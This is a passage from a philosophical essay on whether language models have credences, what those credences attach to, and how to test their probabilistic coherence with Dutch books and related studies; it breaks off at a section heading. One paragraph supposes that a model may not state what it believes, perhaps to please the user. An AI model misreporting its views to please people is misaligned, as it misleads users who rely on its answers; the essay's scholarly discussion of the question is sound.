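A puzzle about scientific evidence led Garber to a different weakening in 1983. In 1915 Einstein argued for his new theory of gravity by showing that it explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for more than half a century. On the usual account of learning, a known fact e can't raise anyone's confidence in a theory h, because if P(e) is already 1, the probability of h given e is the same as the probability of h alone. Garber argued in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* that scientists become more confident in such cases because they discover that the theory implies the known fact. A logically omniscient thinker can't discover this, because she is certain of every implication from the start.

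He also thought it absurd to treat ignorance of logic and mathematics as irrational but ignorance of other facts as merely unfortunate. In his view, not knowing the smallest prime above a million is no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress has.

Garber's solution was to give up the idea of one perfect language for all of science and build a small language for each problem. The language for Einstein's problem would contain the theory h, the evidence e, the sentence "h entails e" and whatever can be built from these with "not", "and" and "or". The calculation treats each of the three as an atom, with no internal structure, and counts any combination of their truth values as a possible world. "h entails e" is false in some of those worlds, so a credence below 1 in it is coherent even if h does entail e. The scientist still knows what the sentence means and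 uses that knowledge when she chooses her initial credences, but the meaning doesn't enter the calculation.

In Garber's numerical example, the credence in h is 0.4, the credence in e is 1 and the credence in "h entails e" is 0.4. The credence that h and "h entails e" are both true is 0.3. Learning the implication raises the credence in h from 0.4 to 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. Garber also wanted "h entails e" to behave like an implication, so he added a condition under which anyone certain of both h and "h entails e" must be certain of e. He proved that credences in sentences of the form "A entails B" can still lie strictly between 0 and 1, except where A is a tautology and B is a contradiction.

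Garber's method allows S2, S3 and S5 to differ in credence from S1 as separate atoms, and it allows "7 × 8 = 56", the second half of S6, to have a credence below 1. But S4 is the double negation of S1, and Garber requires certainty about every truth that depends only on "not", "and" and "or". S1 and S4 must therefore have the same credence unless the theorist enters S4 as an atom and ignores its negations. Garber's general method permits this, since it lets the choice of atoms depend on the problem, and the choice would fairly describe a reader who takes in S4 whole.

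### Too strict or too loose

Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, object that Garber replaces one impossible standard with another. They quote Ellery Eells, who pointed out in 1985 that even a small language contains enormously complicated logical truths, about which Garber still requires certainty. With 30 atomic sentences, there are more than a billion combinations of truth values to check. Skipper and Bjerring also think Garber misdiagnoses the problem. People fall short of logical omniscience because they have limited time and mental resources to reason in their language, and giving them a smaller language doesn't represent those limits.

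Critics say Hacking's rule is far too loose. He deliberately put no general conditions on what a person must recognise as impossible, so no entailment, however trivial, has to constrain anyone's credences. As a partial remedy, he suggested blaming people who would lose to a bookmaker who knows no more logic than they do. Eells answered that by this standard a person is rational as long as she isn't aware of her own incoherence. Yet people reason logically every day. In an example from Skipper and Bjerring, someone knows that her boss is in a generous mood only if the boss cycled to work, sees no bicycle in the rack, and decides to ask for a pay rise another day. A theory should represent this ability as well as its limits.

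The same choice arises for the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's "impossible worlds", in which logical falsehoods may be true. If such worlds must obey some weaker logic, people have to be omniscient in that logic, and if they obey none, any credences are allowed. In intuitionistic logic, which is weaker than classical logic, "not not A" doesn't always imply A, but A still implies "not not A". A coherent believer could therefore be more confident of S4 than of S1, but not less. The invented probabilities, 0.97 for S1 and 0.90 for S4, violate this requirement.

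Skipper and Bjerring themselves model which conclusions a person can reach with the resources she has. Pettigrew's rule can also be criticized as too loose, because a person who has never reasoned about anything has ruled out nothing. He responds by treating the failure to reason as a separate fault, and he uses I. J. Good's theorem about the value of information to say when someone deserves criticism for staying ignorant of a logical truth. It is a further question whether a model that can explain double negation on request could be ignorant in this way.

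None of these rules requires the objects of credence to be sentences. Pettigrew deliberately leaves the objects open, requiring only that each be true or false in every personally possible world, and uses sentences in his examples for convenience. A theorist can therefore accept the weaker rule without believing that credences attach to sentences. She can also assign credences to sentences and keep the strict rule. But the weaker rule doesn't help if the objects are sets of logically possible worlds, because S1 and S4 are then the same object.

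### Sentences on the page and sentences in the head

The sentences that credences attach to might belong to a public language such as English, or they might be sentence-like representations inside the believer. *Objects of thought?*, a paper on what belief reports refer to, begins with Arthur Prior's objection to the public-language version. Prior imagined Robinson Crusoe trembling at the words "The cat is on the mat" written in the sand. *Objects of thought?* extends the point to belief. The logician Gottlob Frege could believe that his system led to a paradox without knowing the English sentence that reports his belief, or any English at all.

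Defenders of sentences have usually replied that a belief only has to match the sentence in content. Donald Davidson called this relation "samesaying". Others, including Hartry Field and Mark Richard, proposed that a believer has a sentence in her head that plays the same role in her thinking as the public sentence does in the language. This proposal assumes the language of thought hypothesis, which holds that thought takes place in an inner language.

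On the public-language version, a language model's credences attach to strings such as S1, as they appear in a prompt, so S1, S2 and S5 can each have their own credence. Chalmers rejected this version for people because creatures without language also have beliefs, but that objection is weaker for a system that learned nearly everything it can do from text.

On the internal version, credences would attach to patterns of activation that work like sentences. The model would at least need parts, such as those for Everest, K2 and "higher than", that it could recombine and use in later reasoning. S1 and S2 might produce the same internal sentence. The model would then have one credence in it, and any gap between the outputs would come from turning words into the internal sentence or turning the credence back into words. S1 could also produce different internal sentences after different instructions.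 Differences between a model's answers are therefore weak evidence about the internal version, because they fit almost any account of which strings share an internal sentence.

Classifiers trained on activations don't settle this either. They can show that a model's activations carry information about whether a sentence is true, but the thing being scored for truth needn't have the structure of a sentence. Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions change when the prompt asks for a judgement, which suggests that what the model represents depends on more than the sentence being judged.

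### From different values to different objects

The case for sentence-bound credence in language models usually starts from their sensitivity to wording. In full, the argument runs as follows:

1. A model gives different values to sentences that are true in exactly the same possible situations.
2. These values are the model's credences.
3. For a given believer at a given time, each object of credence has only one value.
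4. So the objects of its credences are more fine-grained than sets of possible worlds.
5. So the objects of its credences are sentences.

Li and colleagues' results for two descriptions of the same label support the claim that the values differ, at least for some kinds of rewording and some models. The claim may be false for particular pairs of sentences, such as S1 and S3 or S1 and S4.

It is much less certain that the values are credences. Qwen's next-token probabilities and its stated numbers differed for the same claims, so at most one set can be its credences. Even the better set may be credences plus measurement error. If S1 gets 0.97 and S2 gets 0.93, the model may have a single credence of 0.95 that each prompt shifts by 0.02. The argument requires differences too large or too regular for measurement error to explain.

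Describing a believer with a credence function assumes that the believer has only one credence in each object, since a function gives one output for each input. Saul Kripke's example of Pierre shows why someone might doubt this assumption. Pierre grows up speaking French and accepts "Londres est jolie" because he has heard that London is pretty. He later moves to an unattractive part of London, learns English without translating from French, and accepts "London is not pretty", not realising that the two names refer to the same city. It isn't obvious whether Pierre believes that London is pretty. One could say that he has two conflicting opinions about a single claim, each linked to a different set of habits and memories. A language model might be divided in a similar way, because nothing in its design makes it use the same stored opinion for every wording. On this description the objects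 of credence can stay coarse-grained, but the believer as a whole no longer has a single credence function.

If all three premises hold, the intermediate conclusion follows, and sets of possible worlds can't be the objects of credence. But it doesn't follow that sentences are, because the same reasoning would rule them out too. S1 gets different values inside different frames. In the invented results for three methods of elicitation, S1 ranged from 0.80 to 0.97, which is wider than the range across all six mountain sentences. Real models showed a similar pattern in Li and colleagues' tests, where the probabilities of both Jev and Qwen changed more when the same label moved from a yes-or-no question to a list of labels than when the two equivalent descriptions were switched.

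If the smaller difference shows that the two descriptions are different objects, the larger one shows that each frame creates a different object too. The objects of credence would then be whole prompts. If a model states 90% and then 85% in reply to an identical prompt, the same reasoning would give each occasion its own object. Such credences would be useless for predicting anything, because no two answers would be about the same thing.

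A defender of the view that credences are assigned to sentences can reply that the variation between frames is measurement error, and average it out. This is sensible, but it needs a justification that doesn't apply equally to differences in wording. Otherwise a defender of propositions can average over S1, S2 and S4 in the same way. Stability can't be the justification. A gap between S1 and S3 that reappeared in every frame would be a regular effect of the name, but the gap between yes-or-no questions and lists of labels is a regular effect too.

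Another possible justification is that changing the frame keeps the judged sentence the same, while changing the wording replaces it. This is true of "Everest is higher than K2. True or false?" and "How likely is it that Everest is higher than K2?", which both contain S1, but not of "Which is higher, Everest or K2?", which doesn't. An answer to that last question is evidence about a credence in S1 only if the question is about what S1 expresses, so a researcher who uses it is already grouping prompts by meaning.

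Strings can also be too coarse. "It is raining here" means one thing in a conversation about Vienna and another in a conversation about Ghent, and a model given both weather reports should assign it different probabilities in the two conversations. If strings were the objects of credence, this sensible behaviour would mean giving one object two values. A defender of sentences therefore has to pair each string with a context or an interpretation, and the context then serves much of the purpose propositions were meant to serve.

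Sentences aren't the only fine-grained objects that credences could be assigned to. According to Pettigrew, Chalmers considers several others, including sentences in the language of thought and propositions combined with a "guise", the way someone thinks of them. Some of these would distinguish S1 from S3 but treat S1 and S5 as the same, which no theory that assigns credences to strings can do. Wording-sensitivity by itself gives no reason to prefer sentences to these alternatives.

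### Church's translation argument

S5, the French translation, raises a difficulty that the other mountain sentences don't. The logician Alonzo Church published an argument about it in 1950, which philosophers have often taken to be fatal to sententialism. His target was the view that a report such as "Pierre believes that snow is white" is about Pierre and the English sentence "Snow is white". Applied to a model, the argument goes as follows. Suppose that

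(a) The model is 97% confident that Everest is higher than K2

just means

(b) The model is 97% confident in "Everest is higher than K2".

Then the French translations of (a) and (b) should also have the same meaning. The translation of (a) is "Le modèle est sûr à 97 % que l'Everest est plus haut que le K2". The translation of (b) leaves the quoted words in English, since it is about those words: "Le modèle est sûr à 97 % de « Everest is higher than K2 »". A reader who knows only French learns from the first that the model is confident that Everest is higher than K2, but learns from the second only that it is confident in some foreign sentence. So the translations differ in meaning, and (a) can't mean the same as (b).

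Stephen Schiffer made a related objection. Zoltan speaks only Hungarian, and somebody tells him that Pierre believes the English sentence "Snow is white". If sententialism is right, Zoltan now knows that Pierre believes that snow is white, but he has no idea what Pierre believes. Similarly, someone who can't read French might see from a printout that a model gives S5 a probability of 0.95 without knowing what it is 95% sure of.

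*In Defence of Sententialism* (Felappi 2014) accepts that the French or Hungarian speaker learns less, but denies that this shows anything about what the report refers to. Quotation marks display the words inside them, and people who know the language can't help understanding those words, which is why writers avoid printing obscenities even inside quotation marks. Suppose two fluent English speakers hear "Pierre said: 'La neve è bianca'" and only one of them knows Italian. Only she finds out what Pierre said, although both heard the same utterance, referring to the same sentence, and both understood the English perfectly. So what a listener learns from a report can vary while its reference stays the same.

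According to Felappi, the same thing happens in Church's argument. An English reader of (b) understands the quoted sentence automatically and so learns about the mountains, as she would from (a). The French reader of the translation doesn't understand the quoted English words and so misses that information. A translator of (b) can leave the quoted words in English, which preserves the reference, or translate them, which preserves what readers learn, but can't do both. On this view, Church mistakenly inferred a difference in reference from a difference in what people learn.

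Felappi's reply seems to me to succeed against Church's argument as stated, because the example of the two listeners is hard to dispute. But it defends a view about what belief reports refer to, and the question about language models is what their credences attach to. A report might refer to an English sentence to describe a credence that attaches to something else, much as a weather report uses the numeral "20" to describe a temperature, which is not itself a numeral. The reply therefore removes an objection to sentence-bound credence but gives no reason to accept it.

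The remaining problem arises in practice with multilingual models. Suppose a model gives S1 a probability of 0.97 and S5 a probability of 0.95. If its credences attach to public sentences, it has separate credences in the English and French sentences, and a researcher who tests it only in English has no direct evidence of its French credences. Attributing separate credences is accurate for someone like Pierre, who never connects "Londres" with "London", but less natural for a model that translates S1 into S5 on request. By the inequality for sentences, if a coherent model is 99.9% sure that S1 and S5 agree in truth value, its credences in them can differ by at most 0.001.

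Haller and colleagues' results for translated statements suggest that the connection between languages is imperfect, although a classifier could find the information harder to read in one language even if the model's credence were the same in both. Still, a model whose information about mountains depended heavily on the language of the question would resemble Pierre more closely than one that gave the same answers in both languages.

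Researchers nevertheless routinely report results across languages. A researcher who tests a model in French and writes in English that it is 95% confident that Everest is higher than K2 is using an English sentence to describe an answer to a French one. A defender of public sentences can say that the report is true because S1 and S5 match in content, a relation Davidson calls samesaying, but she must then explain when two sentences match. *Objects of thought?* argues that defenders of sentences either leave this relation undefined, so that nobody can tell when a report of belief is true, or define it in ways that need much more work. It similarly objects that defenders of propositions have to explain what it is for a fear, for instance, to have a proposition as its content.

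## When two values for one claim are a fault

Whether two sentences have the same content also matters for deciding whether a model is mistaken to give them different probabilities. The standard way to show a mistake is to construct a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, but this requires first settling which outcomes are possible.

### What the Dutch book theorem needs

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a bet on a claim has a stake S and a betting quotient q. The buyer pays qS for the bet and receives S if the claim is true. According to the Dutch book theorem, if a person's betting quotients violate the probability axioms, there is a set of bets at those quotients on which one side is certain to lose. Credences are incoherent if using them as betting quotients allows such a set of bets.

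The proof takes the axioms one at a time. For the addition axiom, suppose that A and B can't both be true, and that a person's quotients for A, for B and for "A or B" are a, b and c, where c is less than a + b. A bookmaker sells her a $1 bet on A and a $1 bet on B, and buys a $1 bet on "A or B" from her. She has paid a + b dollars and received c. If A or B is true, she wins $1 on it and owes $1 on "A or B", and if neither is true, nobody pays anything, so she loses a + b − c dollars in every case. If c is greater than a + b, the bookmaker reverses the bets. Lehman and Kemeny proved the converse for finite sets of bets in 1955, showing that quotients that obey the axioms never allow a guaranteed loss.

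The Dutch book is better understood as a symptom of credences that don't fit together, since the argument doesn't require anyone to lose money. An incoherent person can refuse to bet, and a bookmaker who reversed the bets would guarantee her a gain.

Whether bets on S1 ("Everest is higher than K2") and S3 ("Chomolungma is higher than K2") guarantee a loss depends on which combinations of truth values are possible, as it did with S1 and S4. At the invented probabilities of 0.97 and 0.88, someone who buys a $100 bet on S1 and sells one on S3 loses $9 if the sentences are both true or both false, and gains $91 if only S1 is true. Her loss is certain only if S1 can't be true while S3 is false, and the theorem doesn't establish whether that is possible.

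*Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems* sets out several ways to decide. They lead to different verdicts on the mountain sentences:

| What counts as possible | Is a loss certain on S1 and S3? | Is a loss certain on S1 and S4? |
|---|---|---|
| Every way the world could have been | Yes, because Everest could not have been a different mountain from Chomolungma | Yes |
| Every way the world might be, given what the bettor knows | Only if she knows that the names belong to one mountain | Only if she can see that the two negations cancel |
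| Every reinterpretation of the non-logical words | No, because "Chomolungma" could be a name for K2 | Yes |

The last row follows a proposal in Mahtani's *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* (2015), which is based on the textbook definition of logical inconsistency. On this proposal, a set of bets shows incoherence only if it loses under every interpretation of the claims. Pust, in *Dutch Books and Logical Form*, objects that this fails to support highly plausible requirements of coherence. S2 ("K2 is lower than Everest") seems to illustrate this. "Higher" and "lower" are not logical words, so a person could give S1 a credence of 0.97 and S2 0.10 without being incoherent in this sense.

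Anyone who calls a model incoherent because it gives S1 and S3 different probabilities is therefore assuming that the sentences can't differ in truth value. That assumption is the coarse-grained view of content, which the Dutch book doesn't independently support. *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems* goes further, concluding that such theorems can't justify any principle of rationality, because choosing one reading, accepting all of them and combining them each lead to problems.

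### Betting against fifteen models

The assumption is easier to defend when the events are ranges of numbers. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about the next day's return on a stock. For each of 100 combinations of stock and date, they gave the model the previous 60 daily returns, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, without naming the company. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1. These ranges and their combinations make 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. They asked for the probability of each event in a separate session, so the model couldn't adjust one answer to fit another.

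They then computed the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading at the model's probabilities. Let pᵢ be the model's probability for event i, and bᵢ the amount bet on it, which is negative for a bet against it. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i occurs in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

guaranteed profit = the maximum, over all bets whose sizes add up to at most 1, of the minimum, over all outcomes j, of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)

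This is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve exactly. The profit is zero if and only if the probabilities are coherent.

In one unusually incoherent case, the model gave probabilities of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, so its probability should have been their sum, 0.7833. A bettor trading at the model's probabilities can buy a third of a unit on each narrow range for a total of 0.7833/3, or 0.2611, and sell a third of a unit on the wide range for 0.8167/3, or 0.2722. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, and the bettor keeps about 0.0111.

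The same figure measures how far the model's probabilities are from the nearest coherent set. Moving each of the three numbers by 0.0111 gives 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056, which are coherent apart from rounding, and no smaller adjustment would work. A profit of 0.20 therefore means that at least one of the model's probabilities has to move by 20 percentage points to make the set coherent.

Average profit ranged from 0.002067 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2. A model that answered 0.5 to all 14 questions would allow a profit of 0.25. Accuracy varied much less. The Brier score, which is the average squared distance between the probabilities and the outcomes, ranged from 0.1966 to 0.2157, and answering 0.5 every time would score 0.25.

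The contrast arises partly because nobody can predict tomorrow's return well. Even the best forecaster's Brier score therefore stays far above zero, whereas any model could in principle reach a profit of zero. But sampling error doesn't explain the contrast. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in profit and only 32 in accuracy. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.91, so the more coherent models also tended to be slightly more accurate.

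Andrews and Sarkar used GPT-OSS-120B to study what makes incoherence worse. Some prompts included a note from the person asking for the forecast, such as that she had had coffee that morning or that her phone battery was at 70%. Most of the seven notes significantly increased the profit, some about tenfold. The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism and from one in which the person admitted to knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of about 70%. A stray number could do this by pulling every answer towards 0.7, including the probabilities of an event and its opposite, which can't both be 0.7. Naming the company also increased incoherence, and adding a headline about it increased it more, although a headline may be relevant to the forecast.

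Asking about all 14 events in one query reduced the profit almost to zero, so the model could produce coherent probabilities when the events appeared together. Averaging repeated answers helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs.

Andrews and Sarkar caution that coherence is a property of a model's responses, "which may or may not correspond to 'true' model beliefs in a meaningful sense". Coherent forecasts can also be inaccurate, as they would be if a forecaster were certain that every stock would rise by exactly 150%. The measure also depends on which questions are asked, since adding events to the list can raise the profit but never lower it.

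### Explaining every error away

The three probabilities in the stock example are incoherent only if the two narrow ranges together make up the whole wide range. Someone defending the model could reply that the model treats the wide range as including a further possibility that neither narrow range covers. The probabilities would then be coherent, with 0.0334 on that possibility.

This defence always works. Suppose a model gives S1 a probability of 0.97 and "Everest is not higher than K2" a probability of 0.60. If we treat the two sentences as unrelated, there are four combinations, and multiplying the probabilities gives each combination a weight:

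| S1 | "Everest is not higher than K2" | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.582 |
| True | False | 0.388 |
| False | True | 0.018 |
| False | False | 0.012 |

The weights add up to 1 and reproduce both probabilities exactly. The defender only has to accept that the model gives a 58% chance that Everest both is and is not higher than K2. The same multiplication works for any list of sentences and any numbers between 0 and 1, so if we may add possibilities without restriction, no set of probabilities is incoherent.

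Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, objects to a theory by Robbie Williams that requires a person's credences to fit the worlds she thinks might be actual. Suppose she says that the probability of rain tomorrow is one half, the probability of snow is one half, and the probability of rain or snow is three quarters. This breaks the addition rule if she thinks that it can't both rain and snow. But her numbers are a reason to think that she allows for both, and if we interpret her that way, she has made no mistake. Dogramaci admits that he has no argument for his key assumption, that we should never call someone irrational if we can avoid it just by attributing an extra possibility to her.

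Williams suggested to him that something besides a person's current opinions, such as the logic she accepts, could limit her possibilities. Someone who accepts classical logic would then have no contradictory worlds among her possibilities, whatever she says at the moment. But she would also have to be certain of everything that follows by classical logic from what she is certain of, including theorems no one has proved. Williams conceded that his theory either leaves the possibilities open and requires nothing, or limits them and brings back logical omniscience.

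Dogramaci's assumption is doubtful for language models, because attributing an extra possibility to a model commits the defender to a prediction that may be false. Credences are useful because they help predict other answers. If a model really gave a 58% chance to Everest's both being and not being higher than K2, it should give a similar probability when a researcher asks about exactly that combination. If the answer is close to zero, the defender invented the extra possibility.

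### Asking the model about the link

Dogramaci's own solution builds on Hacking's idea that people have to respect logical facts only when they know them. He changes "know" to "can know", since otherwise a person could escape the requirement by refusing to believe the obvious. A person can know what follows in simple steps from what she knows, but not a remote theorem for which she has no proof. Dogramaci also borrows a restriction from Gilbert Harman, who argued that nobody should clutter her mind with consequences that don't interest her. One of the resulting rules applies to any two claims p and q that a person has considered, or ought to have considered. If she can know that it is not the case that p is true and q is false, her credence in q must be at least as high as her credence in p.

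The link doesn't have to be a truth of logic. In Dogramaci's example, a detective knows that exactly one of the butler and the maid committed the murder, so her credences in the two possibilities should add up to 1. The rule therefore covers S3 as well as S4. A person who can know that S1 and S3 are either both true or both false must give them equal credence, because she must give each at least as much credence as the other.

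Dogramaci argues that requirements like this one rest on rules about reasoning. When a person considers two claims and can know how they are linked, she has to raise one credence or lower the other because of that link. This suggests that we should show the believer the link and see what happens to the gap between two probabilities before calling it a fault. The test below is a proposal for doing this, and none of the studies described so far has run it.

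1. In separate conversations, ask for the probability of S1 and the probability of S3, many times each and in several frames, and average the answers for each sentence.
2. In further conversations, ask for the probability that the two sentences are either both true or both false.
3. If that probability is low, supply the missing fact, that Chomolungma is the Tibetan name for Everest, and ask again.
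4. Put the fact, and the statement that the two sentences are therefore both true or both false, at the start of every prompt. Then repeat the first step and compare the new gap with the old one.

The limit for a coherent gap is, as before, 1 minus the probability that the two sentences agree. The results could fall into four patterns:

| Does the model accept the link at first? | What happens to the gap once every prompt includes the link? | Interpretation |
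|---|---|---|
| No | It closes | Ignorance, like Tom's about Orwell and Blair, and no fault |
| Yes | It closes | The model had the information but did not use it |
| Yes, or after being told | It stays above the limit | A fault, even under Hacking's relaxed rule |
| No, even after being told | It stays | The probabilities fit together, but the model has failed to take in a fact |

When the gap stays above the limit, the defender can no longer appeal to possibilities in which S1 and S3 differ, because the model gives them almost no weight. She could say that the model accepted the link as a claim about another pair of objects, or that the model needs a further link to connect the first one with the two sentences. But either reply would let anyone avoid accepting the conclusion of any argument.

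It is harder to judge the case where the model already accepts the link and a reminder closes the gap. Dogramaci's rule applies to claims that a person has considered together or ought to have, and a model answering a question about S3 in a fresh conversation hasn't been asked about S1. A person carries her opinion of Everest from one conversation to the next, so we expect her to notice the mismatch. Whether we should expect the same of a chatbot depends on what we use it for.

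The test needs controls. A remark about coffee was enough to change a model's forecasts, so mentioning Chomolungma's other name might change the numbers even if the model doesn't use it to connect the sentences. Researchers should repeat the last step with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as one about another mountain's name. They should also ask about S1 and S3 in separate conversations, because a model that sees both can copy its earlier number. For S4 there is no fact to supply, so the prompt could instead explain that two negations cancel.

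Two existing results come close to this test. GPT-OSS-120B became almost perfectly coherent when Andrews and Sarkar listed all 14 events together, so its incoherence without the full list looks like a lapse. Imel and Qi's reminder about complementary claims did not reliably make their small models more consistent. The models' inconsistency looks more like a real fault, though Imel and Qi did not report whether they accepted the reminder.

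### Whether the rules apply to a model

A gap that survives the test is a fault only if the model is the kind of thing that ought to be coherent. *Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Hase and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes irrational things from arational ones. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she breaks norms that apply to her, but those norms don't apply to a toaster, which is arational.

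Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model's training determines which description fits. A belief is defective if it is false, but there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant. After pretraining, a model's internal states are judged by how well they help to predict text. They may represent the world, but a false, simpler picture would be better by this standard if it predicted the text better. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that these states are not beliefs. There is also no reason for such a model to be consistent, since the text it learns from is full of contradictions. People ought to be consistent because the world they are trying to represent contains no contradictions.

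Post-training can change the standard. If human raters reward true answers, the model's internal states acquire the function of being true, and Hofweber and colleagues think these states can then be beliefs, to which coherence norms apply. Connecting the model to the world through a camera, or training it on text selected for its truth, might have the same effect. They acknowledge the difficulty that raters reward what the raters believe to be true.

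They rely on Joyce's accuracy argument to get from the aim of truth to the probability axioms, but it leaves open the same question as the Dutch book argument. Replacing the probabilities of 0.97 for S1 and 0.88 for S3 with 0.925 for each lowers the total squared distance from the truth by about 0.004 if both sentences are true or both are false. If S1 is true and S3 is false, the replacement raises the distance from about 0.775 to 0.861. The argument therefore counts against the original probabilities only if S1 and S3 can't differ in truth value. Dogramaci also rejects the argument as a basis for logical omniscience. Being certain of Fermat's last theorem before anyone had proved it would have been accurate but not rational.

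Wording causes a further problem for Hofweber and colleagues. They define a model's credence in a proposition by applying the normalised principle, which Keeling and Street reject, to the question "Is it the case that p?" But a researcher has to put a sentence in the place of p, and S1 and S3 may give 0.97 and 0.88. If the two sentences express one proposition, the definition gives that proposition two credences, so the model doesn't yet have a credence function that could obey or violate the axioms. We could assign credences to sentences and require matching sentences to agree, or average over wordings, but Hofweber and colleagues do neither.

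They also explain why it is hard to tell whether an inconsistent chatbot is irrational. Pretraining requires it to model contradictory text, while post-training for truthfulness requires it to be consistent. If its answers contradict each other, it may be failing to be consistent or succeeding at modeling contradictory text. They suggest pretraining models on text, probably artificial, whose contradictions researchers control. For S1 and S3, contradictory training text is an unlikely explanation, since hardly anyone writes that Everest is higher than K2 and that Chomolungma isn't.

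This ambiguity also affects the results of incoherence studies. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, tested models on claims with indeterminate truth values and concluded that the models can't provide "rational and coherent representations of probabilistic beliefs". The incoherent probabilities they found are consistent with a model having irrational credences or having none. Keeling and Street doubt that a model's reports are good evidence for credences, because models learn to imitate human language by mechanisms unlike those behind human speech. Even if a model has no credences, incoherent probabilities are a defect in a forecasting tool, just as inconsistent readings are a defect in a thermometer. Hofweber and colleagues call a system that does what it is supposed to do rational in a "deflationary"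 sense, and a tool can fail to be rational in that sense without having any beliefs.

### Scatter, bias and human judgment

People also give incoherent probabilities, and psychologists often explain them without supposing that the underlying beliefs are incoherent. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, looked for the human pattern in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of LLaMA 2, all now old. They used 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England, and asked separately about each event and several combinations. They then checked identities that should equal zero, including these two:

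P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

In people, the average for identities like the first, with as many plus signs as minus signs, is close to zero. It is above zero with one extra plus sign and about twice as high with two. We would expect this if every answer had a similar upward bias, since the biases cancel only when the signs balance. The four models showed the same pattern, though the larger models' averages were closer to zero.

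One explanation, the Bayesian Sampler, assumes that a person has a coherent underlying probability θ. To judge an event, she draws N samples from this probability, roughly as if she imagined N occasions and counted how often the event occurred. She then combines the count with a prior expectation that probabilities are near the middle, whose strength is β. Her average answer is:

average answer = (Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

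With N = 8 and β = 1, this is 0.8θ + 0.1. Suppose her underlying probabilities are coherent, with 0.5 for A, 0.3 for "B and not A" and 0.8 for "A or B". Her answers will average 0.50, 0.34 and 0.74, and the second identity will be 0.10 instead of 0. Another theory, probability theory plus noise, attributes the pattern to random errors in the samples. The models' answers did not favour either theory. Zhu and Griffiths prefer the Bayesian Sampler on theoretical grounds, and they assume that the models report their underlying probabilities truthfully.

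If either theory were right about language models, a model's credences could be coherent even when its answers weren't, and asking the same question many times would not remove the incoherence, because the bias would be the same every time. But Zhu and Griffiths point out that answering 0.5 to everything would produce similar deviations, and newer models don't all deviate in the same direction. Potash found that Claude Haiku 5.5 tended to give conjunctions a higher probability than its other answers implied, as people often do, while Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to give them a lower one.

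Random scatter is easier to excuse than bias. Someone who says 94% on Monday and 96% on Tuesday, with no new evidence, has been inconsistent, and a bookmaker could profit by buying a bet from her on Monday and selling it back on Tuesday. But we would usually say that she had reported an unchanged opinion imprecisely. The same goes for a model whose answers scatter around a single value, as long as the scatter averages out. Its probabilities are unreliable as betting prices, but they aren't evidence of incoherent credences. This excuse doesn't apply to GPT-OSS-120B's stock forecasts, which hardly varied between runs, or to the models whose incoherence persisted across Potash's three wordings.

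With the prior above, the Bayesian Sampler's average answers for a claim and its negation always add up to 1, so it can't explain why Qwen3.8-27B's next-token probabilities for such pairs fell well short of 1 on average. It also predicts the same average answer for S1 and S3, unless the wording affects how many samples go into the answer. An unfamiliar name might do this by making the relevant information harder to use, although Zhu and Griffiths did not test paraphrases. With θ = 0.99 and β = 1, 48 samples give an average answer of 0.97 and 7 samples give 0.88, so a single credence could produce both invented probabilities. For a false claim with θ = 0.01, the familiar wording (48 samples) would give 0.03 and the unfamiliar one (7 samples) 0.12. Researchers could therefore check this explanation by testing both true and false claims, since unfamiliar wording should lower the probabilities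 of true claims and raise those of false ones, moving both towards one half.

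## When many answers reveal one belief

If a single credence can produce different answers to different questions, researchers can try to infer the credence from the answers. They collect many of a model's answers about one claim, find the number that best accounts for them, and check whether it predicts answers not used to estimate it. This number is a *latent degree of belief*. Philosophers disagree about whether predicting behaviour in this way is enough to show that a system has beliefs.

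### Belief as the best explanation of behaviour

According to *interpretationism*, a view associated with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has whatever beliefs and desires best explain its behavior, and its inner workings don't directly matter. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes a system's desires as the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs as whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote them. A woman who leaves home with an umbrella may believe that it will rain and want to stay dry, or believe that it will be hot and want shade. If she also takes in the washing and cancels a picnic, the first explanation is better. For an interpretationist, believing that it will rain consists in fitting this pattern.

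Other philosophers require an internal representation, a state inside the system that stands for some way the world could be and helps cause behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein think that language models have such states. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, then used classifiers to read the contents of each square from its activations with an error rate of 1.7%. But a model could represent the world accurately and still behave too erratically for beliefs and desires to explain what it does, so Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models have beliefs.

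They think sensitivity to prompts may be the most serious threat to the claim that models have beliefs and desires, and they suggest two replies. One is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs. The other is that the model has stable beliefs and goals but doesn't always say what it believes, perhaps because it aims to please the user. Taken to its limit, the first reply assigns a separate believer to every prompt, which is as useless for prediction as assigning a separate object of credence to every prompt. A researcher who accepts the second reply has a reason to infer beliefs from many answers, since any single answer is poor evidence.

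### Four conditions for a belief inside the model

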